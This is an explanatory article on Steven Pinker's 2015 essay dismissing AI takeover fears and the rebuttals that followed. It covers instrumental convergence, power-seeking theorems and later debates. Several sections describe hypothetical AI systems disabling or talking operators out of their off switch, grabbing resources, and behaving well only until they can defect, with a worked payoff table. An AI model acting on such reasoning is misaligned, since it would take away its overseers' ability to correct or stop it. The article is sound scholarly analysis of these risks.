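# Steven Pinker's "Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating": the argument, the rebuttals and the later debate

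## What did Pinker argue in his 2015 answer?

The website Edge published *Thinking Does Not Imply Subjugating*, a short essay by the Harvard psychologist Steven Pinker, in January 2015. Pinker argues that the fear of AI takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting control over human society against people's wishes, rests on a mistake about what intelligence is. He thinks people who expect a very clever machine to seize power attribute to intelligence in general a drive that evolution gave to human males.

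John Brockman, the literary agent who runs Edge, puts one question a year to many scientists and writers. His 2015 question, *What Do You Think About Machines That Think?*, drew 186 responses. His prompt mentioned "superintelligence", a word taken from the title of a 2014 book by the Oxford philosopher Nick Bostrom, which means an AI that far exceeds people at nearly all intellectual tasks. Brockman also quoted the physicist Stephen Hawking, who had just warned that full AI "could spell the end of the human race". The warning made headlines around the world, though Hawking was answering a question about an upgrade to the system he used to speak, according to the BBC's *Stephen Hawking warns artificial intelligence could end mankind*.

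The AI researcher Steve Omohundro noted in *Edge Essay* (2015) that the contributors did not see each other's answers before submitting. Pinker was therefore replying to a general mood, and could not have read Bostrom's contribution, *A Difficult Topic* (2015). Bostrom wrote that superintelligence could be the best or the worst thing ever to happen, and he asked for more research on how to control it. Much of that research is now called alignment, which means making an AI system's goals and conduct match what people intend.

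### Reasoning as computation

Pinker opens with a line from the seventeenth-century philosopher Thomas Hobbes, "Reasoning is but reckoning". He takes it to mean that a physical process of calculation can do what people call thinking. He says Alan Turing's work on computing machines and early models of networks of simplified neurons bore this out. In this view of the mind, beliefs are a kind of information, thinking is a kind of computation, and motivation is a kind of feedback and control. Thinking and motivation are therefore different parts of the mind, a distinction that becomes important later.

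Pinker accepts that if thinking is computation, a machine could in principle match the human mind and exceed it. He doubts that anyone will build such a machine, because "we will probably never see the sustained technological and economic motivation" to do so. Inventors of the car did not need to copy the horse, and a device that drives a car or predicts an epidemic can likewise pay for itself even if it cannot attract a mate or feel disgust at rotting meat.

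The comparison supports only part of his conclusion. It gives good reason to expect that useful AI won't resemble a person, with a person's appetites and fears. But cars became faster than horses, and a company might pay a lot for a machine that reasons better than its staff across many kinds of work, even if the machine has no interest in mates or carrion. Pinker's economic forecast also needs an argument that there is no market for general problem-solving ability, which he does not give.

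### Slow progress and ordinary engineering

Pinker then calls the fear of AI a waste of emotional energy. He says it is closer to the Y2K bug than to the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs. The Y2K bug was a date-handling fault that many people expected to crash the world's computers on 1 January 2000.

One of his reasons is that human-level AI is "still the standard 15-to-25 years away", as it always has been, and that many of the advances then in the news had shallow roots. He grants that experts have sometimes dismissed inventions that arrived soon afterwards, but notes that they have also predicted nuclear-powered cars and underwater cities that never came, so their record doesn't justify a hasty conclusion either way.

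Some of the people he was arguing against held views on timing that were not far from his. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI, had set out its position two months earlier in *Three misconceptions in Edge.org's conversation on "The Myth of AI"* (2014). MIRI cited a survey of highly cited AI scientists whose median answers gave human-level AI a 10% chance by 2024, a 50% chance by 2050 and a 90% chance by 2070. It added that Bostrom and many of its own researchers leaned towards later dates than these. The quarrel was over what the waiting time was for. Pinker saw decades in which problems would show up and engineers would fix them, and so no cause for alarm. MIRI thought the problem was hard enough to need several decades of preparation, and so wanted people to start at once. (Progress over the following decade was much faster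 than either side had expected.)

His other reason is that engineers routinely build in safeguards. A safeguard is any feature or procedure meant to keep an AI system from doing harm, such as a way to switch it off. Pinker finds it "bizarre" to think that roboticists would leave safeguards out. He says they would need only the common sense that already goes into designing food processors, table saws, space heaters and cars, not special rules of robotics or a new moral philosophy.

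Pinker considers a version of the worry about accidents, in which an AI system with several goals might pursue one, such as commandeering energy, at the expense of another, such as human safety. He replies that this could happen only if AI arrived faster than people could design precautions. He thinks progress is "hype-defyingly slow" and that there will be time to learn from each small deployment, with people making the adjustments at every stage.

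The table-saw comparison may not hold for an intelligent system. The designer of a saw guard has to anticipate the ways a hand can meet the blade, and the saw cannot devise new ones. But an intelligent system, by Pinker's own definition a few lines later, finds new means to its goals, and some of those means may get around a precaution designed without them in mind. Pinker would presumably point to feedback, since engineers can watch a weak system do something unexpected and correct it before building a stronger one. This is a serious answer, but it assumes that dangerous failures will appear early, while the system is still weak and people can still undo the damage.

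### The argument about motives

So far Pinker has dealt with a machine that does harm by mishap. He next asks whether an intelligent system would deliberately disable its safeguards, and answers with a question of his own: "Why would it want to?" This is the heart of the essay and the source of its title. One can set the reasoning out in four steps:

1. Intelligence is the ability to find new means to a goal.
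2. The goals are extraneous to the intelligence. In Pinker's words, "Being smart is not the same as wanting something."
3. The will to dominate, which is wanting power over others for its own sake, comes from natural selection in one primate species. Despots and serial killers are products of that history, which shaped "testosterone-sensitive circuits" in the brain.
4. So a superintelligence need not have a will to dominate.

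Pinker says that fears of takeover "project a parochial alpha-male psychology onto the concept of intelligence". An alpha male is the top-ranking male in a group of social animals. Pinker calls this psychology parochial because people know intelligence mainly from their own species, where it comes with rivalry over rank, and they assume that it always does.

Pinker and his critics agree on steps 1 and 2. These steps come very close to what Bostrom calls the orthogonality thesis, the claim that nearly any level of intelligence can go with nearly any final goal, which is a goal an agent wants for its own sake. MIRI said it was glad to find Pinker in agreement. But the thesis alone is not reassuring, because it implies that a superintelligence need not care about people, just as it need not want to rule them.

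Pinker's four steps show only that a clever machine "need not" have a will to dominate. To show that it probably will not have one, he would have to add that nothing else will supply that drive. Mark Pagel, an evolutionary biologist, reasoned much as Pinker did in his answer to the same Edge question, *Machines That Can Think Will Do More Good Than Harm* (2015). He wrote that self-interest belongs to things that evolved to stay alive and reproduce, and that computers do not mind being switched off. But he named an exception that Pinker's essay does not include. If machines had to compete for electricity or fuel to survive, and could change their own behaviour, they could become self-interested and eventually as capable of cruelty as people are. Pagel thought people would have to start this process themselves.

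At least one contributor that year came close to making the mistake Pinker describes. The computer scientist Daniel Hillis predicted that thinking machines would be "ambitious, hungry for power" like their makers, in a passage that MIRI's *Edge.org contributors discuss the future of AI* reproduces. Another contributor, the AI researcher Joscha Bach, sided with Pinker. He attributed the human desire for power to primate evolution, and expected artificial minds to start out with the motives of whatever organisations used them. Pinker's criticism fits Bostrom and MIRI poorly. MIRI had itself dismissed the idea that AI systems would be megalomaniac despots as anthropomorphism, the ascribing of human traits to non-human things.

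Pinker also finds it telling that so few "techno-prophets" imagine AI developing "along female lines", able to solve problems but with no wish to kill innocents or rule civilization. Readers have often quoted this remark since. It is partly a joke about a mostly male profession, but it also supports his argument. Women are as intelligent as men and, in Pinker's view, have much less of the drive that produces despots, so intelligence and the desire to dominate are separable even within one species. The remark is weaker as a guide to what AI will be like. Women are also products of natural selection, which gave both sexes attachments to others as well as rivalries, and by step 2 a machine gets neither from intelligence alone. Michael Shermer, the founder of *Skeptic* magazine, repeated both the alpha-male sentence and the female-lines sentence approvingly in *Artificial Intelligence Is Not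 a Threat—Yet* (2017).

### Two dangers, two replies

Pinker's arguments about safeguards and motives address different dangers, and either can be wrong even if the other is right. They are easy to read as one argument because he moves from the first to the second within a few sentences.

Pinker's answer to accidental harm is engineering: safeguards, slow progress, and people who correct each system as they go. His points about testosterone and primates have no bearing here, because a system that sacrifices human safety to commandeer energy is dangerous whether or not it enjoys power. If progress were fast, or if early systems hid their faults, this reply would be much weaker, and his claim about motives could not make up for that.

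Pinker argues that a machine would have no motive to deliberately sabotage the safeguards. This argument would hold no matter when a superintelligence was built, provided that only a will to dominate could lead a machine to disable its off switch. Critics dispute that condition. They argue that staying switched on could be an instrumental goal, which an agent has only because it helps the agent reach a final goal.

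Pinker concedes that someone could build a battalion of robots for mass destruction, and the robots would need no motives of their own because the builder would supply them. But he argues that several conditions would all have to hold. Someone with both a thirst for pointless mass murder and technical brilliance would have to recruit and manage a team of perfect secrecy, loyalty and competence. The plot would then have to survive detection, betrayal, police stings, blunders and bad luck. The overall probability is the product of the probabilities of each step, given that the earlier steps have happened. Pinker gives no figures, but if there were four steps with a one in ten chance each, the overall probability would be one in ten thousand.

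The arithmetic is right, but the result depends heavily on how one describes the steps. Real conspiracies sometimes succeed even when the conspirators are far from perfectly loyal or competent. A builder might also have a purpose, such as winning a war or holding on to office, and could then draw on the resources of a state. Pinker's chain of steps fits a film villain, as he acknowledges when he goes on to put aside "the sci-fi disaster plots".

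Pinker ends by writing that the computational theory of mind has never explained why there is subjective experience, and that he used to think nobody could test the proposed explanations. One of them is that any sufficiently complicated self-regulating system has experiences. He would take that idea seriously if a robot built to monitor itself and pose scientific questions asked, unprompted, why it had experiences.

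### The versions of 1997 and 2014

Pinker had made most of the argument about motives eighteen years earlier, in the first chapter of *How the Mind Works* (1997), where he asks what a robot should want. He starts from the three laws that the novelist Isaac Asimov gave his fictional robots. A robot must not harm people or let them come to harm; it must obey orders, unless they conflict with the first law; and it must protect its own existence, unless that conflicts with the other two.

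Pinker praises Asimov's third law, crediting him with seeing that self-preservation does not emerge by itself in a complex system and that someone has to program it in. As evidence, Pinker notes that robot-makers watch their creations shear off their own limbs, and that some of the cleverest machines in the world are smart bombs, which destroy themselves. The other two laws puzzle him. He asks why anyone would command a robot to do no harm when it would be easier never to command it to do harm. He concludes that Asimov, like nearly everyone, took the human capacity for evil to be part of intelligence itself, whereas Pinker argues that malevolence "does not come free with computation".

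Pinker then argues that a desktop computer won't turn wicked, and asks a question he would use again in 2015: even if it could, "why would it want to?" He suggests some possible prizes, including more floppy disks and control of the railways. A rebellious computer would also have to fear the technician with a screwdriver. Pinker reuses the screwdriver in the 2015 essay, where the people who supervise AI development hold it.

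Pinker's 2015 answer leaves out one part of the 1997 passage. There, after calling aggression a challenging engineering problem, he adds that the "kinder, gentler motives" are one too, and asks how anyone would design a robot to keep people from harm. Earlier in the chapter he retells a thought experiment by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, in which a robot goes to fetch its spare battery from a room with a time bomb in it. The robot pulls out the wagon holding the battery, but the bomb is on the wagon too, so it comes along. The robot pursued its goal without malice but failed to work out a side effect. Pinker uses the story to show how hard it is to build common sense into a machine. That point fits poorly with his later confidence that safeguards require only the common sense of a table-saw designer.

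The essay's immediate forerunner was *The Myth Of AI* (2014), an Edge conversation from two months earlier, on 14 November. In it, the computer scientist Jaron Lanier argued that talk of AI as a new form of life was a kind of religion, and a harmful one. He asked his audience to imagine cheap killer drones and said it would make little difference whether teenagers or an algorithm sent them out, because the danger lay in the drones. Brockman invited comments of up to 500 words, and Pinker was among the eighteen people who replied.

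Pinker's November comment, as MIRI quotes it, contains the alpha-male sentence, the definition of intelligence and the line about despots and serial killers in nearly the same words as the 2015 answer. In the comment, he asked why robots would want to "depose their masters, massacre bystanders, or take over the world". In the January answer, he left out the phrase about massacring bystanders and replaced the question with a statement about what other people assume.

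In a reply that was online by 18 November, MIRI accepted that superhuman AI would have no lust for power but said this was beside the point, because taking over the world would help with almost any goal an AI might have, even calculating the digits of pi. In the January essay, Pinker comes nearest to answering this in his sentence about commandeering energy, where he says there will be time to prevent it.

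## Can a machine seek power without a will to dominate?

Pinker's critics think a machine can seek power without a will to dominate, and they start from an account of intelligence much like his. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) takes intelligence to be skill at predicting, planning and matching means to ends. Pinker's later definition is nearly the same, and both men conclude that intelligence leaves the final goal open. Bostrom's orthogonality thesis concerns only which minds are possible, and he adds in a footnote that a possible mind may still be hard to build. He also allows for odd exceptions, such as a mind that urgently wants to be stupid and so may not stay intelligent for long.

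Bostrom's second thesis, instrumental convergence, conflicts with Pinker's inference that a machine without a will to dominate would have no reason to disable its safeguards. The thesis is that agents with very different final goals would share some instrumental goals, such as staying in operation and gaining resources. If Bostrom is right, Pinker's four steps could all be true and the machine might still resist anyone who tried to turn it off.

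### Staying on as a means

Omohundro (2008) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that almost any goal-seeking system would tend to improve itself, protect its goals from alteration, avoid harm and acquire resources. He called these tendencies drives and said they would be present "unless explicitly counteracted". In *The Basic AI Drives in One Sentence*, Omohundro (2016) reduced the argument to the example of a chess robot. A robot whose goal is to play good chess should try to stay on, because it can't play once someone turns it off. He wrote that his nine-year-old nephew understood this easily, while adults at his lectures stood up red in the face to dispute it.

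Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, makes the same point about a robot sent for coffee. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, cites him for the line that you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. In the 2014 Edge conversation where Pinker had commented, Russell wrote that he expected any sufficiently capable system to prefer to go on existing and to acquire resources, "not for their own sake, but to succeed in its assigned task" (quoted in MIRI's *Brooks and Searle on AI volition and timelines*, 2015). He also warned that if an objective depends on only some of the things a system can change, the system will often push the rest to extreme values, and people may care about one of those. Pinker's example of an AI that commandeers energy at the expense of safety is a case of this.

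Bostrom's argument does not require a machine to value survival for its own sake. He could accept Pinker's 1997 example of smart bombs, since a smart bomb needs to survive only until it reaches its target. Bostrom also notes that software can copy itself. If another copy will finish the job, shutting one down may not hinder the agent's goal.

Giving a machine a modest goal may not stop it from seeking more resources. Bostrom imagines an agent that wants to make exactly 32 paperclips. Once it has made them, it can use further resources to check repeatedly that it has the right number and that they meet the specification. Each check is less useful than the last, but the agent continues as long as it has nothing better to do and using the resources has no downside for it. Even a small downside would eventually stop it, which limits the argument.

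### The off switch in numbers

Suppose a machine has a 0.9 chance of completing its task if people leave it running, and there is a 0.2 chance that they switch it off first. Its chance of success is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72 if it leaves the switch alone and 0.9 if it disables the switch. Suppose also that the finished task is worth 1 and that the machine's goal includes a penalty for interfering with the switch.

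| | Only the task counts | Penalty of 0.1 | Penalty of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leaves the switch alone | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Disables the switch | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.60 |

The machine does better by disabling the switch if the penalty is below 0.18, and worse if it is above. The calculation has no term for rank, rivalry or the enjoyment of power. Pinker asked why a machine would want to disable its safeguards, and in this example the reason is that the switch lowers its chance of finishing the task. But the example doesn't show that anyone would build a machine whose goal counts only the task, and disabling a switch falls far short of AI takeover.

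Pinker's appeal to good design is relevant again here, because designers could try to include a large enough penalty in the machine's goal. Omohundro already allowed for this with his "unless". In his own answer to the 2015 Edge question, which MIRI excerpts, he again expected harmful conduct only if people failed to design in human ethical values. The two sides therefore still disagree about how hard the design work is.

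Designing such a penalty looks harder than putting a guard on a saw. The gain from disabling the switch grows with the value of the task, so a job worth ten times as much needs a penalty ten times as large. The penalty also has to cover the right acts. If it applies only to disabling the switch, a machine that talks its operators out of using the switch still gains the extra 0.18 without penalty. *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (Thorstad 2024) restates a more general result of this kind, which Tsvi Benson-Tilsen and Nate Soares proved in 2015. Roughly, if there is a limit to how much an agent cares about some region of the world, it will strip that region of resources whenever it can gain more than that limit elsewhere. Thorstad, a philosopher at Vanderbilt University, replies much as Pinker might, that the designers in the model set how much weight the agent gives to the region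 where people live and could simply make it large.

The table also assumes that an attempt to disable the switch always works. If people would notice a failed attempt and shut the machine down at once, trying would improve its chance of finishing only if the attempt had a probability of success above 0.8. At 0.8, the chance of finishing is 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, the same as if the machine left the switch alone. A machine with a 50% chance of success would therefore leave the switch alone, since trying would cut its chance of finishing to 0.45. With the same goal and enough skill, it would try. This is a problem for Pinker's plan to learn from each small deployment, because a weak system may behave well only because it is weak. Bostrom similarly warns about an agent that cooperates only until it expects another strategy to serve its goal better. Pinker's plan would still catch systems that overestimate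 their odds and try too early.

### Does the charge of projection hit its target?

MIRI answered Pinker directly twice, both times in response to his November 2014 comment. Luke Muehlhauser, who then ran the institute, wrote the first reply. He quoted his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky's remark that an AI need neither love nor hate people, who are "made of atoms it can use for something else". In Muehlhauser's example of a machine calculating digits of pi, people are in the way because they hold resources that could become computing power and because they might interrupt the work, for instance with nuclear bombs or a rival AI.

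Rob Bensinger wrote the second reply in a footnote to MIRI's post of 8 January 2015. He accepts the orthogonality thesis but denies that it extends to instrumental goals, because two agents that want unrelated things may still find the same means useful.

Pinker's charge of projection is wrong about these writers. Bostrom opened his 2012 paper by warning against projecting human motives onto machines. He wrote that an AI could be far less human in its motives than a space alien, because the alien would at least have evolved. He also objected to Omohundro's word "drive" because it suggests an urge. People fill in their tax returns to avoid trouble that would interfere with their other goals, he pointed out, but nobody would say they have a drive to do it. A machine could disable its off switch for the same kind of reason, without any will to dominate.

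The charge is stronger against some of the supporting arguments. Bensinger compares an indifferent AI to an invasive species, and says nature is violent "not because it is male but because it is inhuman". But species compete because natural selection favours whatever replicates, and Pinker's point is that machines lack that history. Bensinger concedes that an AI need not make decisions the way an animal does, so the comparison mostly just makes readers question their intuitions.

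The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, finds a less obvious case of projection. Some people had told him that a superintelligence would gather resources because doing so would cost it little. He replies that a cost is something an agent doesn't want, so a claim about a machine's costs is a claim about its desires. Anyone who accepts the orthogonality thesis should be wary of making such claims by reasoning alone.

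Pinker's "female lines" remark separates intelligence from the will to dominate, but it doesn't address instrumental convergence. Women who have no wish to rule anyone still save money, lock their doors and avoid being killed, mostly so that they can pursue other goals. Instrumental convergence is a claim about this kind of behaviour. Pinker's comparison is also narrow because it covers only human minds. Bostrom says the philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill seem vastly different to people but are close neighbours in the space of possible minds.

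### What the theorems prove

Several researchers have tried to prove that most goals favour seeking power. In 2021, Alexander Turner and colleagues published the result that has drawn the most follow-up work. *Institutional AI* (2026), a paper on AI governance, summarises it as showing that certain symmetries in an environment are enough to make optimal policies tend to seek power over it. In the model, as Thorstad explains it, an agent moves among a finite number of states, each state carries a reward, and later rewards count for less. A policy is a rule for what to do in each state, and an optimal policy earns the most reward. Roughly, a state gives an agent more power if the agent could do well from there under many different rewards. To define "most" rewards, Turner and colleagues start with one assignment of rewards to states and consider every way of shuffling those rewards among the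 states.

A toy case shows why most ways of assigning rewards favour staying on. A machine can let people switch it off, which leads to one final state, or it can stay on and choose among three others. Only the final states carry rewards, and the four rewards are all different. In 18 of the 24 ways to assign them, the highest reward goes to a state that the machine can reach only by staying on. Staying on is therefore optimal in three quarters of cases, because three of the four final states require it.

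Gallow gets a weaker result from a broader set of goals. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires are a random draw from all possible desires, and asks which acts she is more likely to choose than chance alone would predict. For any two acts with different expected consequences, infinitely many desires favour each one. He finds that Sia tends to favour acts that leave less to chance, preserve her desires, or give her more choices later. He finds no general tendency towards survival, resources or self-improvement. If all she wants is to bring someone a quart of milk as soon as possible, hoarding resources would only slow her down. Rhys Southan, Helena Ward and Jen Semler doubt the tendency to preserve desires, arguing in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals.

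Gallow also distinguishes the claim that having power would be useful to a machine from the claim that pursuing it would be rational, which Bostrom conflates. Having a billion dollars would help most people with their plans, but few try to get it, because the attempt would take up their lives and probably fail. Pursuing power may be irrational for a machine for the same reasons, even if having it would be useful. The version of the switch example in which the attempt can fail illustrates this.

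Tarsney defends more of the original claim. He shows that on several definitions power is, to differing degrees, a convergent instrumental goal, without assuming that the agent maximises the kind of reward that Turner and colleagues use. But he also proves that the ranking of options by power is incomplete. Often nobody can tell which of two options gives an agent more power without knowing what the agent wants, and then convergence can't be used to predict its choice. A choice between money and a loyal staff might be one such case.

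The gaps shrink as the available power grows. If one option lets an agent bring about any outcome, it is at least as good as every alternative, whatever the agent's goal. Tarsney therefore thinks convergence is more useful for predicting the behavior of agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. This does little to help Pinker, because Bostrom and MIRI had been writing about such agents. These results are reassuring mostly about machines with ordinary options.

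### Random goals and trained systems

Nobody will choose a real system's goal by assigning rewards at random. The figure of 18 in 24 counts possible assignments, not how likely a developer is to pick each one. If the developers in the toy case give the highest reward to the state in which the machine has let people switch it off, they have chosen one of the other six. Thorstad calls this weakness designer neutrality. The theorems show at most that designers need to use some judgment, which Pinker never doubted. Thorstad adds that training may not give a system the goal of maximising its reward. The reward determines which behaviour the training strengthens, and the system may internally learn something quite different from seeking reward.

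Training could also make power-seeking more likely than it would be if a system's goals were drawn at random. Developers mostly reward systems for finishing tasks. If an interrupted run earns no reward, training will favour any behaviour that prevents interruptions, whether or not anyone intended it.

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, accepts that goals will sometimes go wrong in training. One agent, rewarded for reducing the number of unwatered tomatoes it could see, put a bucket over its head. Another learned to open chests with keys, and when keys were plentiful it collected them and ignored the chests. He doubts that such errors lead to catastrophe, which would require a machine to pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity. He points out that money would help with many of his own goals, yet he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get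 away with it, because he also cares about other people and the rule of law.

He also tried Russell's example of a machine that gives everyone tumours so that it can find a cure for cancer faster. He told GPT-4o, OpenAI's 2024 model, to imagine that it was a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, and asked if it would cause the tumours. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. The answer counts against the old idea of a machine too literal-minded to understand what people meant. It is weaker evidence about what a system would do over a long task with the means to act, since a system can describe a moral reason without acting on it.

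Some of the remaining disagreement is about the burden of proof. Thorstad wants a strong argument that machines will be badly misaligned, and hasn't found one. Tarsney's version of the case for concern requires only that people can't be extremely confident, before they deploy a highly capable agent, that training has removed its tendency to seek power. Both could be right, and Tarsney is unsure how hard alignment will be.

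### Motives from human writing and from competition

Even if Pinker is right about where the will to dominate came from, a machine might acquire something like it from humans. Bostrom had suggested that an AI copied from a human brain could inherit human motives. Language models, though not copies of brains, learn from vast amounts of human writing, which is full of ambition, jealousy and revenge as well as kindness.

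Carlsmith (2025), in *Video and transcript of talk on human-like-ness in AI safety*, argues that this kind of training allows human concepts to shape an AI's motives. Joe Carlsmith is a philosopher who works at the AI company Anthropic and was speaking for himself. He contrasts AI training with evolution, which shaped animals to spread their genes though they had no concept of doing so. A language model has concepts of good and bad behaviour and can take on detailed human characters. Carlsmith mostly finds this encouraging, and notes that it has not been very hard to turn models into reasonable assistants. But a model that can play a decent person could presumably play a tyrant too. Attributing human motives to such a system would no longer be the simple error that Pinker described in 2015, because its makers would have trained it on the record of those motives.

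Competition could produce selfish motives even without any human example. If developers or AI systems made many varied copies of a system, and only the copies that held on to computing power were copied again, a concern for survival could spread without anyone designing it in. This concern might begin as a means to other goals and become a goal in itself. Pagel's exception for competing machines rests on a similar idea, and the computer scientist Thomas Dietterich came close to it in his 2015 answer. He thought the dangerous step was letting a system give its "offspring" autonomy and resources, because enough reproduction with variation might set off runaway growth in intelligence.

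Dietterich's remedy was much like Pinker's. He wrote that limiting a new system's resources is easy and that engineers do it every day when they test one. It may be harder for a company whose rivals have stopped doing so. In another of the answers that MIRI collected, Joscha Bach expected that every large corporation and government would have to build and use generally intelligent machines or face extinction.

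## How has Pinker defended the argument since 2015?

Pinker returned to AI takeover in *Enlightenment Now* (2018), a book about human progress with a chapter on threats to human existence. In an essay he adapted from the book for the Canadian newspaper *The Globe and Mail*, he makes the argument about motives in one sentence, writing that intelligence and dominance come together in humans but that a designed intelligence "needn't be saddled with ruthless megalomania". He then turns to an AI that destroys people as a side effect of single-mindedly pursuing a goal they gave it. This scenario is closer to what Bostrom and MIRI feared, and Pinker had given it only a few lines in 2015.

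He set out both replies more fully in *Tech Prophecy and the Underappreciated Causal Power of Ideas*, his chapter of *Possible Minds* (2019), a collection that Brockman edited around the work of the mathematician Norbert Wiener. Wiener had warned that a machine able to learn might not decide as people would wish. Pinker repeats his definition of intelligence and asks again why a robot would want to take over the world. He leaves out testosterone and the "female lines" remark, and says instead that natural selection is competitive, so human reasoning comes bundled with goals "such as dominating rivals and amassing resources".

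People may well have inherited a taste for dominating rivals, but resources fit less easily on that list because they are useful to anything with a goal, whatever its history. This is part of the instrumental convergence thesis. When Pinker discusses motives, he treats the desire for resources as an evolved appetite. He considers a machine that takes resources as a means to another goal only later in the chapter, among the accidents, where he gives a different reply.

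### Artificial stupidity

The accidents are familiar from the AI safety literature. An AI told to maintain the water level behind a dam floods a town. Another, told to make paper clips, uses people's bodies as raw material, and a third makes people happy by putting them on a dopamine drip. Pinker calls these scenarios self-refuting because they assume that people gifted enough to design an all-powerful AI would give it control of the universe without testing it, and that an AI brilliant enough to rewire brains would cause havoc through elementary misunderstandings. He writes that the ability to choose the action that best satisfies conflicting goals "*is* intelligence", not an extra that engineers might forget to install, and that the same is true of the ability to work out what a speaker means. In his view, a machine that pursued one goal and ignored all the others would show artificial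 stupidity, and nobody would put it in charge.

This is a good reply to stories in which the machine misunderstands its instructions. Critics answer that a machine can understand what people want without wanting it, and Pinker's distinction between being smart and wanting something supports them. Suppose the machine at the dam can release water quickly, which scores 10 for hitting the target level but does 100 units of harm to the town, or slowly, which scores 8 and harms nobody. If the machine gives harm a weight of *w*, the quick release is worth 10 − 100*w* and the slow one is worth 8, so the machine floods the town whenever *w* is below 0.02. A more intelligent machine would predict the flood more accurately and could recognize that the townspeople would object, but neither ability changes *w*.

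Balancing conflicting goals therefore depends on how much weight each goal gets as well as on skill, and by Pinker's account intelligence does not determine those weights. His reply would succeed if developers could reliably train a system to pursue what its users intend, because a better understanding of people would then make the system safer. Alignment researchers are trying to find out whether developers can do this.

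Pinker's claim that only foolish designers would give an untested AI control of the universe is stronger, since companies do test their products. But a company could hand over control gradually, first of its purchasing, then its hiring, then its power supply, and each step could look sensible after the last one went well. Testing might also miss a system that behaved well only while it waited for a better chance, as Bostrom had warned.

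Pinker puts much of his trust in institutions. He notes that in advanced societies, death rates from industrial, domestic and transport accidents have fallen by more than 95% from their peaks in the first half of the twentieth century, because governments and engineers used accident statistics to make technology safer. He thinks people who predict an AI disaster ignore this history. This impressive record is his best evidence for his engineering reply, but it comes from accidents that were frequent enough to count and small enough to learn from, which would not be true of an AI takeover.

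Pinker also argues that without human cooperation, a power-hungry AI would be "an impotent brain in a vat", because it would need people to build its processors and supply its electricity. He advises people not to build a malevolent computer that nobody could switch off.

Pinker also argues in the 2018 essay that false alarms can lead to disaster, as when fear of a non-existent "missile gap" with the Soviet Union set off the nuclear arms race of the 1960s. He adds that exotic scenarios compete for attention with climate change and nuclear war, and that people who think humanity is doomed may stop trying to help it. He grants that people's emotions are irrelevant if the risks are real. This argument therefore can't show that AI is safe, but it does give a reason to demand good evidence before raising an alarm.

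A specialist in existential risk criticized the scholarship of the book's chapter on threats, saying that Pinker took at least two quotations out of context, relied on magazine and newspaper articles for scholarly claims, and cited hardly anyone who studied such risks. Other readers liked the book as a whole much more. Aaronson wrote in *Review of Steven Pinker's Enlightenment Now* that the worst factual error he found was the misspelling of his own name in the preface. The complaint about missing scholars matters most for the argument on AI. In *Possible Minds*, too, Pinker answers the paper-clip machine and the dopamine drip but never addresses the general case made by Omohundro and Bostrom.

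### From motives to the meaning of intelligence

Pinker also argued in *Possible Minds* that his opponents misunderstand intelligence. He says they treat it as a "miraculous elixir" that can solve any problem, and that they think animals have a little of it, people have more and a future AI will have more still. He thinks intelligence is a collection of gadgets, each with knowledge of how to pursue certain goals in a certain domain. In his view, it makes no sense to ask when AI will exceed human-level intelligence. He also doubts that a machine could learn everything just by thinking, because it would have to test its explanations against the world, and thinking faster would not make the world run faster.

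Pinker's later debates focused increasingly on his claim that a superintelligence could not exist. If he is right, it matters less what one would want.

In June 2022 the psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argued over whether language models would keep improving as developers made them larger. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson describes the emails that followed in his introduction to *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling*. Pinker, Marcus, Ernest Davis and Douglas Hofstadter were on the whole more impressed by the blunders of OpenAI's model GPT-3, while Aaronson and Alexander were more impressed by its abilities.

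In a 2022 letter, *Will future deep learning models with more parameters …*, Pinker considered whether each larger model would avoid the blunders of the one before. "Perhaps, though I doubt it", he wrote, because huge amounts of training text could at best make up for the lack of a model of the world. He added that even if a model did avoid the blunders, that would not show that it was approaching "Artificial General Intelligence (whatever that is)". Later models could prove his forecast wrong, but better test scores alone could not settle his doubt about the concept of general intelligence.

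Pinker also made the argument about motives in the debate, when he remarked on people who imagine that an intelligent tool will develop "an alpha-male lust for domination". One commenter on *Scott Aaronson and Steven Pinker Debate AI Scaling* at the Alignment Forum, a website for alignment research, was saddened that Pinker had debated AI for years without showing any familiarity with instrumental convergence. Another suggested that he might not have read about it. That seems unlikely, because Pinker and Russell both commented on Lanier's 2014 Edge conversation, where Russell made the argument for instrumental convergence, and they debated AI on a Future of Life Institute podcast in 2020. Pinker may have thought that his replies about engineering and stupidity dealt with it.

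In 2023 the writer Richard Hanania published *Pinker on Alignment and Intelligence*, an email exchange with Pinker that grew out of Hanania's article on diminishing returns to intelligence. Hanania brought up the *g* factor, which psychologists use to summarise the tendency of people who do well on one kind of mental test to do well on others. This doesn't necessarily contradict the gadget theory, because *g* describes differences between people and doesn't show that one mechanism is responsible for all mental abilities. Similarly, athletes who run fast tend to jump well too, although no single organ produces both abilities.

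### The exchange with Scott Alexander

On 20 September 2026 Alexander, annoyed by some of Pinker's social media posts, challenged him on X to a public debate, "anywhere, anytime". He had earlier been more relaxed about Pinker, in a passage included in *Steven Pinker*, a page of quotations. There he told readers who had lost respect for Pinker over AI to treat him as a source of arguments and judge each one, rather than think about respect.

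Six days later, Pinker (2026) declined the challenge in *An Open Letter to Scott Alexander*. He wrote that formal debates with an audience vote reward zingers and "engage the psychology of dominance", and that people who want to bet should bet on predictions that can be checked. He also apologised for any offence and praised Alexander's integrity.

In a second post from the same day, Alexander complained that Pinker's main contribution had been to say, or to promote others saying, that "we're only scared of AI because we're male", that people with unconventional lifestyles can't be trusted, and that they are paranoid. Pinker replied in the letter that he had never criticised Alexander or publicly disagreed with him. He stood by his view that most of the doom scenarios are preposterous, starting with the paper-clip machine, but said that attacking an idea is different from attacking a person.

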